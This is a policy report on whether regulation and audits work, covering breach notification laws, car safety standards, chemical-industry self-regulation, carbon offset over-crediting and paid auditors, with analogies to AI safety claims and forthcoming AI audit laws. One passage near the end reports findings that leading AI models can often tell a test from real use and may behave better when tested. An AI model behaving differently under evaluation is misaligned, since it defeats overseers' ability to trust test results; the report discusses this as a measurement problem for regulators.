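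The states passed their laws at different times, which created something close to an experiment. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare states that had adopted a law with states that had not yet. Suppose two states each begin with 80 complaints per 100,000 people. One passes a law and rises to 90, while the other passes none and rises to 96. Identity theft has gone up in both, but the first state has about 6% less than if it had followed the second. The study made this comparison across all the states at once, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

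They concluded in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average, a small but real benefit. That figure is less certain than its precision suggests, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had put the reduction at just under 2%. But some of the likely errors would make the laws look less effective than they were. People who have received a warning letter are more likely to notice a theft and report it, and, as ChoicePoint showed, one state's law can lead to letters being sent in another.

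The main penalty under breach notification laws has been the notification itself. State fines vary and are often modest, but notifying people costs money and attracts reporters, and a company can avoid all of this by guarding its data better. The people notified can also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, which is a large advantage over New York City's bias audits. The laws still rely on companies to report their own breaches, but hiding one is risky because stolen data tends to turn up in fraud cases.

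The effect of a reporting duty depends heavily on what triggers it. According to Lewis Silkin, the European reform would require companies to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to cause a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. Companies would judge the risk themselves, much as Californian AI developers decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

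### Car safety after 1966

Ralph Nader's car-safety campaign led to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which was meant to reduce road deaths. It required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. Early standards included rules for seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and brakes that still work if half the system fails. Manufacturers certify their own cars, an arrangement that critics of the EU AI Act dislike for AI. But the regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it. Selling a car that fails is illegal, and the manufacturer has to recall the ones already on the road.

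NHTSA's Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that safety technologies linked to the federal standards had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Nobody can count people who didn't die, so he worked backwards from those who did. If D people died while using a device, and the device cuts the risk of death in a crash by a fraction e, then

lives saved = D × e ÷ (1 − e)

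NHTSA estimates that seat belts reduce a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. For every 55 people who died wearing a belt, 100 would have died without one, so belts saved 45 lives. Kahane removed the technologies from his calculation one at a time to avoid counting the same life twice when a car had both a belt and an airbag.

The total measures the effect of the safety technologies, which is larger than the effect of the act. Kahane's count begins six years before the act and includes devices that manufacturers fitted before they were required to. Belts also save only the people who wear them, and in the early 1980s only about one American in seven did. That share rose after 1984, when states began to require belt use, so a good part of the benefit comes from those state laws.

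The economist Sam Peltzman went further in 1975, arguing that drivers who feel protected will drive faster or pay less attention. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before regulation, projected it forward to 1972, and found that actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted without regulation. He concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the devices' benefit, and he saw some signs that drivers and passengers had gained at the expense of pedestrians.

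It is plausible that drivers are less careful in safer cars, but hard to believe that this cancels the whole benefit. If a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 20%, drivers must have 25% more crashes to cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). With seat belts, which cut the risk by 45%, they would need about 82% more. Peltzman's data also ended when many older cars without the new equipment were still on the road. Using more years of data, Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that regulation had saved lives and that careless driving had cancelled only part of the gain.

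In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used the spread of state seat belt laws to test the effects of belt use. They found that more belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others, but that belts saved considerably fewer people than NHTSA's estimate implied. The official total is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The standards still look like a great success, because even half of Kahane's figure would be more than 300,000 lives saved.

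### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of written codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely, and members promised to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance. Members assessed their own progress. The association didn't publish individual companies' results, and in practice it didn't expel anyone for falling short.

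Outsiders could check such a promise only because Congress had also passed a law after Bhopal that made factories report their toxic releases each year. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for their 2000 paper "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions". They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry.

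Companies that joined Responsible Care already polluted more than comparable companies. Their emissions fell over the decade, and the association could truthfully say so. But non-members' emissions fell too, and members improved no faster, with some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that membership without sanctions is most attractive to companies with a poor record, since they get the reputation without having to earn it.

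Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported an even harsher result in 2013. Using data up to 2001, they estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Yet in a companion paper they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Companies may have used the code where it served them, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant and embarrasses every other member, while legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Both estimates rely on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, and the 69% figure is suspiciously large. Still, it would be unfair to call the code a pure sham based on the pollution studies alone.

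The association, now the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme in the 2000s. It required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, and it began to publish some performance figures for each company. These changes fixed the most obvious defects, but it is much less certain that they made members cleaner. Auditors of a management system check that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can pass while still emitting a lot. The council reports long-term falls in its members' emissions, but it could have reported the same in 1996, when a comparison with non-members did not favour its members.

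### How the five compare

| | Duty | Detection | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAN-SPAM** | Modest: spam stays legal if honest and with an opt-out | Poor, because spammers hide | Fines seem not to deter; prison might | Large merchants comply; no detectable fall in spam |
| **GDPR consent** | Substantial: a real chance to refuse | Easy, but too many sites to police | Large on paper, seldom used against ordinary sites | Banners everywhere; a small and partly temporary fall in tracking |
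| **Breach notification** | New: tell the victims | Fair, since stolen data often resurfaces | Mostly the cost and embarrassment of the notice | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |
| **Car safety** | Specific, though some cars already complied | Easy: buy a car and crash it | Recalls, and no sale without compliance | Very many lives saved, probably fewer than NHTSA says |
| **Responsible Care, before certification** | Broad codes | Poor: companies assess themselves | None in practice | No faster cuts in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |

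The car standards did well on every test, helped by the fact that there were only a few manufacturers, all with factories and reputations to lose. Cookie banners show that detecting violations achieves little if nobody follows up. Breach notification should encourage anyone who favours transparency laws, because it got a measurable result without large fines, by making companies disclose something specific and unpleasant to people who could act on it. Responsible Care asked companies to describe their own progress, which is much more comfortable to disclose.

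Rules imposed through a service that many companies depend on can also do more than a statute, as with Gmail's rules for bulk senders. Nouwens and colleagues suggested a similar approach to cookie consent banners. The five consent tools they studied had about 58% of the market, so a regulator could correct thousands of banners by taking action against five suppliers.

The five cases in the table don't show how often technology rules fail. They are included because somebody measured them, and researchers prefer famous laws with good data. Dull rules that everybody obeys attract few papers, as do obscure rules that everybody ignores. Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Car safety, for example, had specific standards, easy testing, strong penalties and a small number of firms, and the table can't show which of these mattered most.

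### Where AI is different

Frontier AI resembles the car industry in one helpful respect, because a few large companies build the most capable models. Companies such as OpenAI are easy to find, unlike people who hide behind networks of hijacked computers.

AI models are very different from cars. Cars of the same make and year are nearly identical, they stay the same for years, and a crash test measures what people care about. A developer can change an AI model within weeks of a test, and customers can connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Researchers also still disagree about what many AI safety tests measure. A detailed technical standard of the kind that worked for steering columns could therefore be out of date before it took effect. Spam also changed quickly, and the successful response came from companies that could update their filters at any time. This is a stronger reason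 to give an AI regulator the staff and legal power to revise its tests often than to have no tests.

Harm from AI is also harder to count. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, so an effect of a few per cent shows up in the data. If a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90% (0.98¹⁰ and 0.99¹⁰), so ten years of data would hardly reveal even this large improvement. Smaller harms, such as fraud or break-ins by AI agents, are common enough to count, but only if somebody collects the reports. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because a separate law had forced factories to publish their emissions. There is no equivalent record for AI, and California's incident reports will not provide one because they are confidential.

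Peltzman's objection may also apply more strongly to AI than it did to driving. There is a limit to how much faster a belted driver wants to go, but a developer with better safeguards has strong commercial reasons to give its models more freedom, for example by letting agents run for days with access to a customer's systems. That could cancel out much or all of the safety gained. This is no more an argument against safeguards than it was against seat belts, but it does mean that a regulator should measure how much harm AI systems cause in use as well as how well they do on tests.

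## What went wrong in carbon offset markets, and does it apply to AI safety?

Responsible Care let chemical companies take credit for pollution cuts that similar companies were making anyway. Carbon offsets have the same weakness. The buyer of an offset pays somebody else to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, then counts the reduction against its own emissions. If the reduction would have happened anyway, the payment does nothing for the climate, and the buyer may keep polluting in the belief that it has made up for the damage.

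Some AI companies claim that the world is safer than it would have been without them, though they don't sell that safety in units, as offset sellers do with carbon reductions. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to check, and researchers have much more practice checking them for carbon than for AI.

### How a forest becomes a carbon credit

Suppose a developer wants to protect a tropical forest by paying for patrols and helping local farmers use less land. It first predicts a baseline, the amount of forest that would disappear without the project. Some years later, it measures how much has gone. A verifier, whom the developer usually hires and pays, checks the figures. A registry then issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project supposedly kept out of the air. Verra, a non-profit that runs one of these registries, also writes the rules for many forest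 projects. A company that uses a credit cancels it in the registry so that nobody else can use it, and claims to have offset a tonne of its own emissions.

In the voluntary market, companies mostly buy credits so they can claim in their reports and advertising to have offset their emissions. In a compliance market, a credit raises the amount a company may legally emit. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an oil refinery under an emissions limit. If the refinery buys a credit from a forest owner who agrees to log less, it may emit an extra tonne.

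The trade leaves the climate no worse off only if the forest owner's reduction meets three conditions. It must be additional, meaning it would not have happened without the money from credits. It must not cause leakage, where the harm moves elsewhere, as when loggers leave one valley and clear the next. It must also be permanent, because a forest that burns down ten years later releases its stored carbon.

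The number of credits depends on the baseline, and the real benefit depends on what would actually have happened:

credited saving = predicted loss − observed loss

real saving = loss without the project − observed loss

Suppose the developer predicts that the forest will lose 1,000 hectares a year, but it loses only 200, so the developer earns credits for 800. Similar land nearby, with no project, lost only 300 hectares, so the project probably saved about 100, and only about one credit in eight is real. If each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer can sell 400,000 credits for a real cut of about 50,000 tonnes. If refineries use all those credits to emit more, the air will hold about 350,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide than if the project had never existed. And if the patrols led loggers to clear another 40 hectares elsewhere, the real saving falls to about 60 hectares.

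Satellites can measure the 200 hectares the forest lost, but nobody can observe how much it would have lost without the project. A modest error in estimating that loss can greatly change the estimated saving. If the comparison land had lost 400 hectares instead of 300, the estimated saving would double from 100 hectares to 200.

### What researchers found when they checked

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much forest each project area would have lost without the project. They looked for areas elsewhere in the same country with similar land and similar pressure to clear it, then combined them in the proportions that best reproduced the project area's forest loss before the project began. Suppose the project area had been losing 3% of its forest a year,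 while area A lost 2% and area B lost 6%. A mixture of three-quarters A and one-quarter B also loses 3%. If A and B lose 1% and 5% a year once the project is running, the mixture loses 2%, which is the best guess for what the project area would have lost without the project.

The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in August 2023, covered 26 sites in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to check their credits. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, these projects expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million (6.1%) represented real cuts. The earlier draft's figures show that buyers had used 14.6 million credits from the same projects by November 2021,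 well over twice the 5.4 million estimated to represent real cuts.

The developers may not have been dishonest. West and colleagues suggest that some of them extrapolated from an alarming period that was already ending, and the rules then let them keep the same baseline for ten years. Others may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

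Wind farms need a different baseline, which depends on whether anyone would have built them without the extra income from credits. The Clean Development Mechanism was a United Nations programme that let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by funding cuts in poorer ones. Developers had to show that a project was unprofitable without credits and profitable with them. If investors wanted a 12% return, a wind farm forecast to return 11% without credits and 12.5% with them would qualify. A slightly pessimistic assumption about wind speeds could turn a true 12.2% return without credits into a forecast of 11%, and officials had little means of checking.

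In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) avoided having to estimate profits. They studied 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. For each of the 476, they looked for an unsubsidised farm built in the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and further from the grid. If a company was willing to build the worse farm without credits, the better one presumably didn't need them either. For example, one subsidised farm in Gujarat had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts, while an unsubsidised farm ten miles away had a capacity of only 7.5 megawatts, poorer wind and a longer grid connection.

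Of the 476 farms, 257 had an obviously worse neighbour that was built without credits. Those 257 farms received 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If polluters used all those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. Handing out the credits by lottery would have wasted fewer of them. The 52% is a minimum, because a farm without such a neighbour might still have gone ahead without credits.

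California tried to remove this kind of discretion by comparing each forest with a regional average. An owner earns credits at the start of a project if the forest holds more carbon than the average, on the theory that the owner might otherwise log it down to that level. But some of the averages mix very different kinds of forest. If half of a region's land is dense forest with 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre and half is sparse woodland with 50, the average is 100. The owner of an ordinary dense forest can then earn 50 credits an acre without changing anything.

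Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits of 65 projects by comparing each with forests of the same type. They estimated that 30 million of the 102.1 million credits, worth about $410 million, should not have existed. That is 29.4% of the total, with a plausible range of 20% to 38%. Owners with naturally dense forest had the most to gain from joining, which economists call adverse selection. The study didn't test whether owners would have logged down to a properly calculated average, so it may have missed other credits for emissions cuts that would have happened anyway.

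Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 such studies covering 2,346 projects. They estimated that 812 million of the 972 million credits involved did not represent real reductions. They put the real share at under 16%, although those totals give about 16.5%.

| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real | What went wrong |
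|---|---|---|
| **Wind power in China** | None detected | Credits made little difference to whether a farm was worth building |
| **Forest management in the United States** | None detected | Owners who already logged lightly joined |
| **Efficient cookstoves** | 11% | Projects overestimated how much people used the new stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| **Destroying the industrial gas SF6** | 16% | Factories had a reason to make more of the gas |
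| **Avoided deforestation** | 25% | Baselines predicted too much clearing |
| **Destroying the refrigerant by-product HFC-23** | 68% | Some factories made extra gas in order to destroy it |

The 16% figure is rough. It may be too low because Probst and colleagues counted a type of project as zero if the studies found no statistically significant reduction, and a real effect can be too small or too variable to detect. It may also be too high because the main cookstove study didn't account for whether people would have bought the stoves anyway, so it may overstate the reduction. The projects studied account for about a fifth of all credits issued, and the rest could be better or worse. Even so, the true share would have to be about three times as high for half the credits to be real.

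### The registry's reply

Verra responded within days of the *Science* paper. Its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the researchers analysed only 24 of Verra's 93 registered projects of this type and argues that they chose poor comparisons. Each synthetic control consisted of one to nine circles of land, some hundreds of kilometres from the project, and the researchers compared projects on Colombia's Pacific coast with land in the Amazon. Verra added that the satellite data were unreliable for this purpose and that a researcher could choose control areas to get the desired result.

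Several of these points are fair. A circle in the Amazon may be a poor comparison for a forest on the Pacific. But Verra also argued that the true counterfactual is "by definition, unobservable", and that objection applies equally to the baselines behind its own credits. Project developers could also choose a favourable comparison, and they earned more if they did.

Several studies that use different methods make the dispute easier to settle. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations of 44 projects. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. A few very large projects account for much of that gap, and without the nine largest, the ratio drops to about four. Three projects had saved more forest than they claimed.

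Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint that the researchers' satellite maps missed a lot of clearing. If that were true, those maps should have shown less clearing inside the projects than the developers' own maps did. They showed more, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. The team couldn't repeat the check in the reference areas, which developers had used to predict deforestation, because the project documents did not report those rates. But it found that the reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and initially had less forest. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 25.5 hours to the protected forest and 13.8 hours to the reference area. People clear land they can get to, so the reference area was likely to lose more trees whether or not anyone protected the project.

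(Some members of this team, including West, wrote the evaluations they were combining, so it isn't a completely fresh pair of eyes.)

In the synthesis, 36 of the 44 projects appear to have slowed deforestation, though the effect was statistically clear in only 12. That fits with the *Science* paper, which tested whether each site had a significant effect by itself. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries, with similar results. Only 19% met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. These projects may have been worthwhile for a donor who wanted to protect a forest, but mostly not for a company that used the credits to cancel out its emissions.

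### Have the reforms worked?

Verra began revising its forest rules in 2020, before most of the bad press, according to its article *REDD has never been easy*. It published the new method, VM0048, in November 2023. Developers no longer choose their own reference areas. Independent data firms estimate how much forest a whole country or state will lose, then use a risk map to divide that loss among all its land, so a project can't claim a larger share than the map supports. Baselines now last six years instead of ten.

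By mid-April 2026, the first credits under VM0048 were close to being issued. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimated that 15 established Brazilian projects would earn about 40% fewer credits on average than under the old rules, and that some would lose 90% or more. Calyx, which sells ratings of carbon credits, found that the new risk maps agreed well with its own, but also that some developers had applied for verification early enough to avoid the maps for one more round. Of nine existing projects seeking verification in Peru and three Brazilian states, only three were likely to use the maps.

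A 40% cut is substantial, but it may not be enough. If it applied to the projects in the 2026 synthesis, they would still claim about six times too much overall (10.7 × 0.6 = 6.4). The Brazilian projects may have started from a smaller exaggeration, so this only suggests how large the problem could be. Developers also still choose the figure for how much carbon each hectare holds and measure the clearing inside their own projects.

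Swinfield and colleagues consider the independent maps a big improvement but object that VM0048 still predicts deforestation. A new road or a change of government can make the prediction badly wrong. They would issue credits only after comparing the project with similar land over the same years. Some newer methods for planting trees and managing existing forests do roughly this. In December 2025, Verra issued 18,326 credits to an American project under a method that keeps updating its baseline from national forest surveys (Verra, 2025). The design is promising, but the scale is very small compared with the nearly one billion credits that Probst and colleagues examined.

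Other researchers doubt that better baselines can fix the market. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, reviewed the literature and found that the most widely used programmes still overstate their impact, often by a factor of five to ten or more, despite repeated attempts at reform. They want to phase out most credits except those for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed 25 years and most should be phased out*. California's experience gives their pessimism some support. Its standard baseline was itself a reform, meant to stop developers from making convenient claims about individual projects, but it encouraged owners of unusually dense forests to apply.

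### Would a worse company have built it anyway?

The offset studies are about carbon, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy works best for the largest claim AI companies make, which is that somebody worse would build the technology if they didn't.

Sam Altman made an early version of this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit. He thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

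A lab's claim to have reduced AI risk depends on a baseline, which is how high the risk would be if the lab didn't exist. Suppose a lab believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6% with it and would be 10% without it. It will credit itself with removing four percentage points of risk. If the chance without it would really have been 7%, it has removed only one point. And if its products pushed rivals to hurry, the chance without it might have been 5%, in which case the lab has added a point of risk. Forest researchers can at least estimate their baseline from similar land with no project, but no one can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic.

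The argument isn't false just because it is convenient. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a chemist called George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do it faster. George may well have a good reason to accept if only the consequences matter, but any chemist could say the same. If five leading AI labs each claim to be keeping someone worse from taking the lead, at least some of them are probably among those the others consider worse.

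The claim that a lab makes the race safer can be partly checked, because if it is true, rivals should copy the lab's precautions more than its haste. There is evidence on both sides. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months, though governments were asking for such documents at the time. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" and rushed out a competitor. We can't tell from either episode what the overall risk would have been otherwise, so a lab that relies on this argument should get about as much credit as an offset developer who predicts the baseline for his own forest.

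### Smaller claims and the same three tests

Additionality is easier to apply to a particular safety measure. If a company announces that it will test its models for dangerous capabilities, outsiders should ask whether it would have done so anyway. The usual practice of the first companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments seems to have already matched what they promised. They resemble the Californian owners of dense forest who qualified for offset credits without changing how they logged. Similarly, a company may take credit for a rising score on a safety benchmark that tracks general ability, when the score would probably have risen anyway as its models became more capable.

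Leakage also has a close counterpart in AI. If one company pauses, customers and researchers may move to a less careful rival, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause. The amount of work that would move needs to be estimated, just as a baseline does, because a pause that sends a tenth of the dangerous work to competitors is much more useful than one that sends all of it.

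AI pledges look weakest on permanence. California's forest programme treats a benefit as permanent if it lasts 100 years, and an owner who deliberately logs the trees sooner has to replace the credits. Anthropic's pledge lasted about two and a half years. A company that withdraws a pledge doesn't have to give back the trust, staff or customers it gained from making it.

The people who rely on the claim may not check it carefully either. Someone who buys coal will weigh it, but a company that buys a carbon credit never receives the tonne of carbon dioxide it represents, and a cheap, doubtful credit works as well in advertising as a good one. An AI developer's investors may likewise be content with a reassuring document. The analogy fits some AI risks better than others, though. A bank that uses an AI agent will suffer if the agent leaks its customers' data, so it has good reason to check for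 that. It has much less reason to find out whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people.

### Where AI differs from carbon

False safety claims are less directly harmful than false carbon credits. In a compliance market, a company that buys a worthless credit can legally emit an extra tonne of pollution. AI companies can't buy safety credits from each other to release more dangerous models, so a false safety claim does harm only if it persuades someone, such as a regulator who delays stricter rules or an executive who approves a release.

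Exaggeration is also harder to measure in AI safety, because safety claims have no common unit and no public register. Researchers could estimate that about a sixth of the carbon credits they studied were real because each credit stood for a tonne of emissions and the registries published each project's location and claims. Verra, one of those registries, deserves some recognition for publishing records that let outsiders show what was wrong.

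AI is much easier to study than a forest in one respect, because a developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 dangerous requests with its filter off and 20 with it on. The filter blocks 380 of them, and nobody has to predict what would have happened without it. Cookstove projects are a small precedent, since Probst and colleagues report that the risk of exaggeration is lowest under a method that meters stove or fuel use directly instead of asking families how often they cook on the new stove.

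Companies could still choose a flattering baseline. If a version of the model with no safety training would answer 900 of the requests, the company might claim that its precautions block 880. But no large developer would sell that version, so it is a poor guide to what the company would otherwise have released. An outside tester should choose the comparison before seeing the results, much as independent firms now draw the risk maps for forests.

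Direct tests can also mislead when the subject knows about them. Families in cookstove studies sometimes change how they cook when a researcher is watching. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading AI models could often tell a test from ordinary use, so a model might behave better in a test than it does with customers. Testing a model with its filter on and off also measures only the filter's effect. It can show that a company has made its own model less dangerous, but a company that wants credit for entering the AI race at all would need different evidence.

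## Can auditors paid by AI companies be trusted?

An outside tester makes a safety claim more credible, but in most industries the company being examined chooses and pays the tester. Carbon-offset developers usually hire their own verifiers, New York employers hire their own bias auditors, and the six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire theirs.

This arrangement gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from an AI developer, and expects five more years of work if it approves the developer's safety controls and none if it doesn't. An honest bad report would cost it $10 million. The penalty test applies to auditors too. If V is the future business that a bad report would lose, q the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor, it is cheaper to be honest when

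qL > V

If the chance of exposure is one in ten, honesty is more profitable for this firm only if exposure would cost it more than $100 million. Even a huge loss L may not be enough to keep an auditor honest. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from consulting for it. The risk of ruin did not make Andersen a careful auditor, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounts turned out to be false.

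An auditor described as "independent" may still have been hired by the company it audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the organisation being audited hired it, and "third-party" only if someone else did, such as a regulator. By these definitions, most of the audits that AI laws call "third-party" are external.

### The Gujarat experiment

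The best evidence on whether hiring and payment affect what auditors report comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to send its pollution control board a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. Plants paid an average of about 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

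Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
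- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

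Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in the band. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

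The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the reform probably did not work only by attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

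Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings are spread). For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, which is more than the legal limit of 30. This result is less certain than the finding on false reports because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

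Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Better auditing changed conduct where the regulator was already willing to punish what the auditors found. Illinois and California have yet to show that willingness.

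The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison isn't randomized. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

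An AI auditor has only a handful of possible large customers, so each has more power over it than a single plant had over a Gujarati auditor, who could find other plants to audit. But an AI auditor's mistakes would also attract far more attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few prominent auditors, but say recent American experience shows that it isn't reliable without a regulator watching. They also suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to understand its client, a regulator could assign it for several years instead of one. That would suit AI, where learning how a company trains and tests its models could easily take months.

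### Europe's audits of online platforms

The closest digital precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't have sold the platform related consulting in the previous year. Platforms have to give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The European Commission and a national regulator receive the report, and the public gets an edited version some months later. As Cen and Alur note, a platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

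These are better terms than Gujarat's plants had, at least on access and consulting, but the platform still picks the auditor. The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. Auditors faulted some platforms on particular duties, so the reports weren't simply whitewash. Reviewers had two main complaints. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. And where the law used a vague term, some relied on the platform's own definition, which in effect let the company help set the standard it was judged against.

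The auditors' silence about open investigations makes it harder to check whether they are honest. A Commission investigation is the closest thing Europe has to the repeat visits in Gujarat, because the Commission examines the same conduct with its own powers and staff. If the auditor gives no opinion on that conduct, the Commission's findings can't be compared with the auditor's. No published study seems to have repeated a random sample of the auditors' tests either. Europe's experience therefore shows that a legislature can make the largest technology companies submit to yearly audits, but not yet how accurate those audits are.

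### The AI audits now being set up

Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits of frontier developers, the first that any American state has required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls.

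In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in places from the final act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the audit provisions don't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. The state doesn't license auditors. An auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

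The limits on copying are reasonable, because someone trying to steal a developer's secrets could target an auditor's laptop. But they also make it harder to check the auditor's work. In Gujarat, the engineers could go back to the same chimney ten days later. If an AI auditor leaves without notes or copies, a second auditor may find that the model has changed and little remains of what the first one saw. The developer could keep a sealed copy of everything it showed the auditor, for the state to open if it doubted the report.

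California has started by regulating auditors instead of developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered AI audits. They can't review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Accountants largely answer to their own licensing board instead of the agency.

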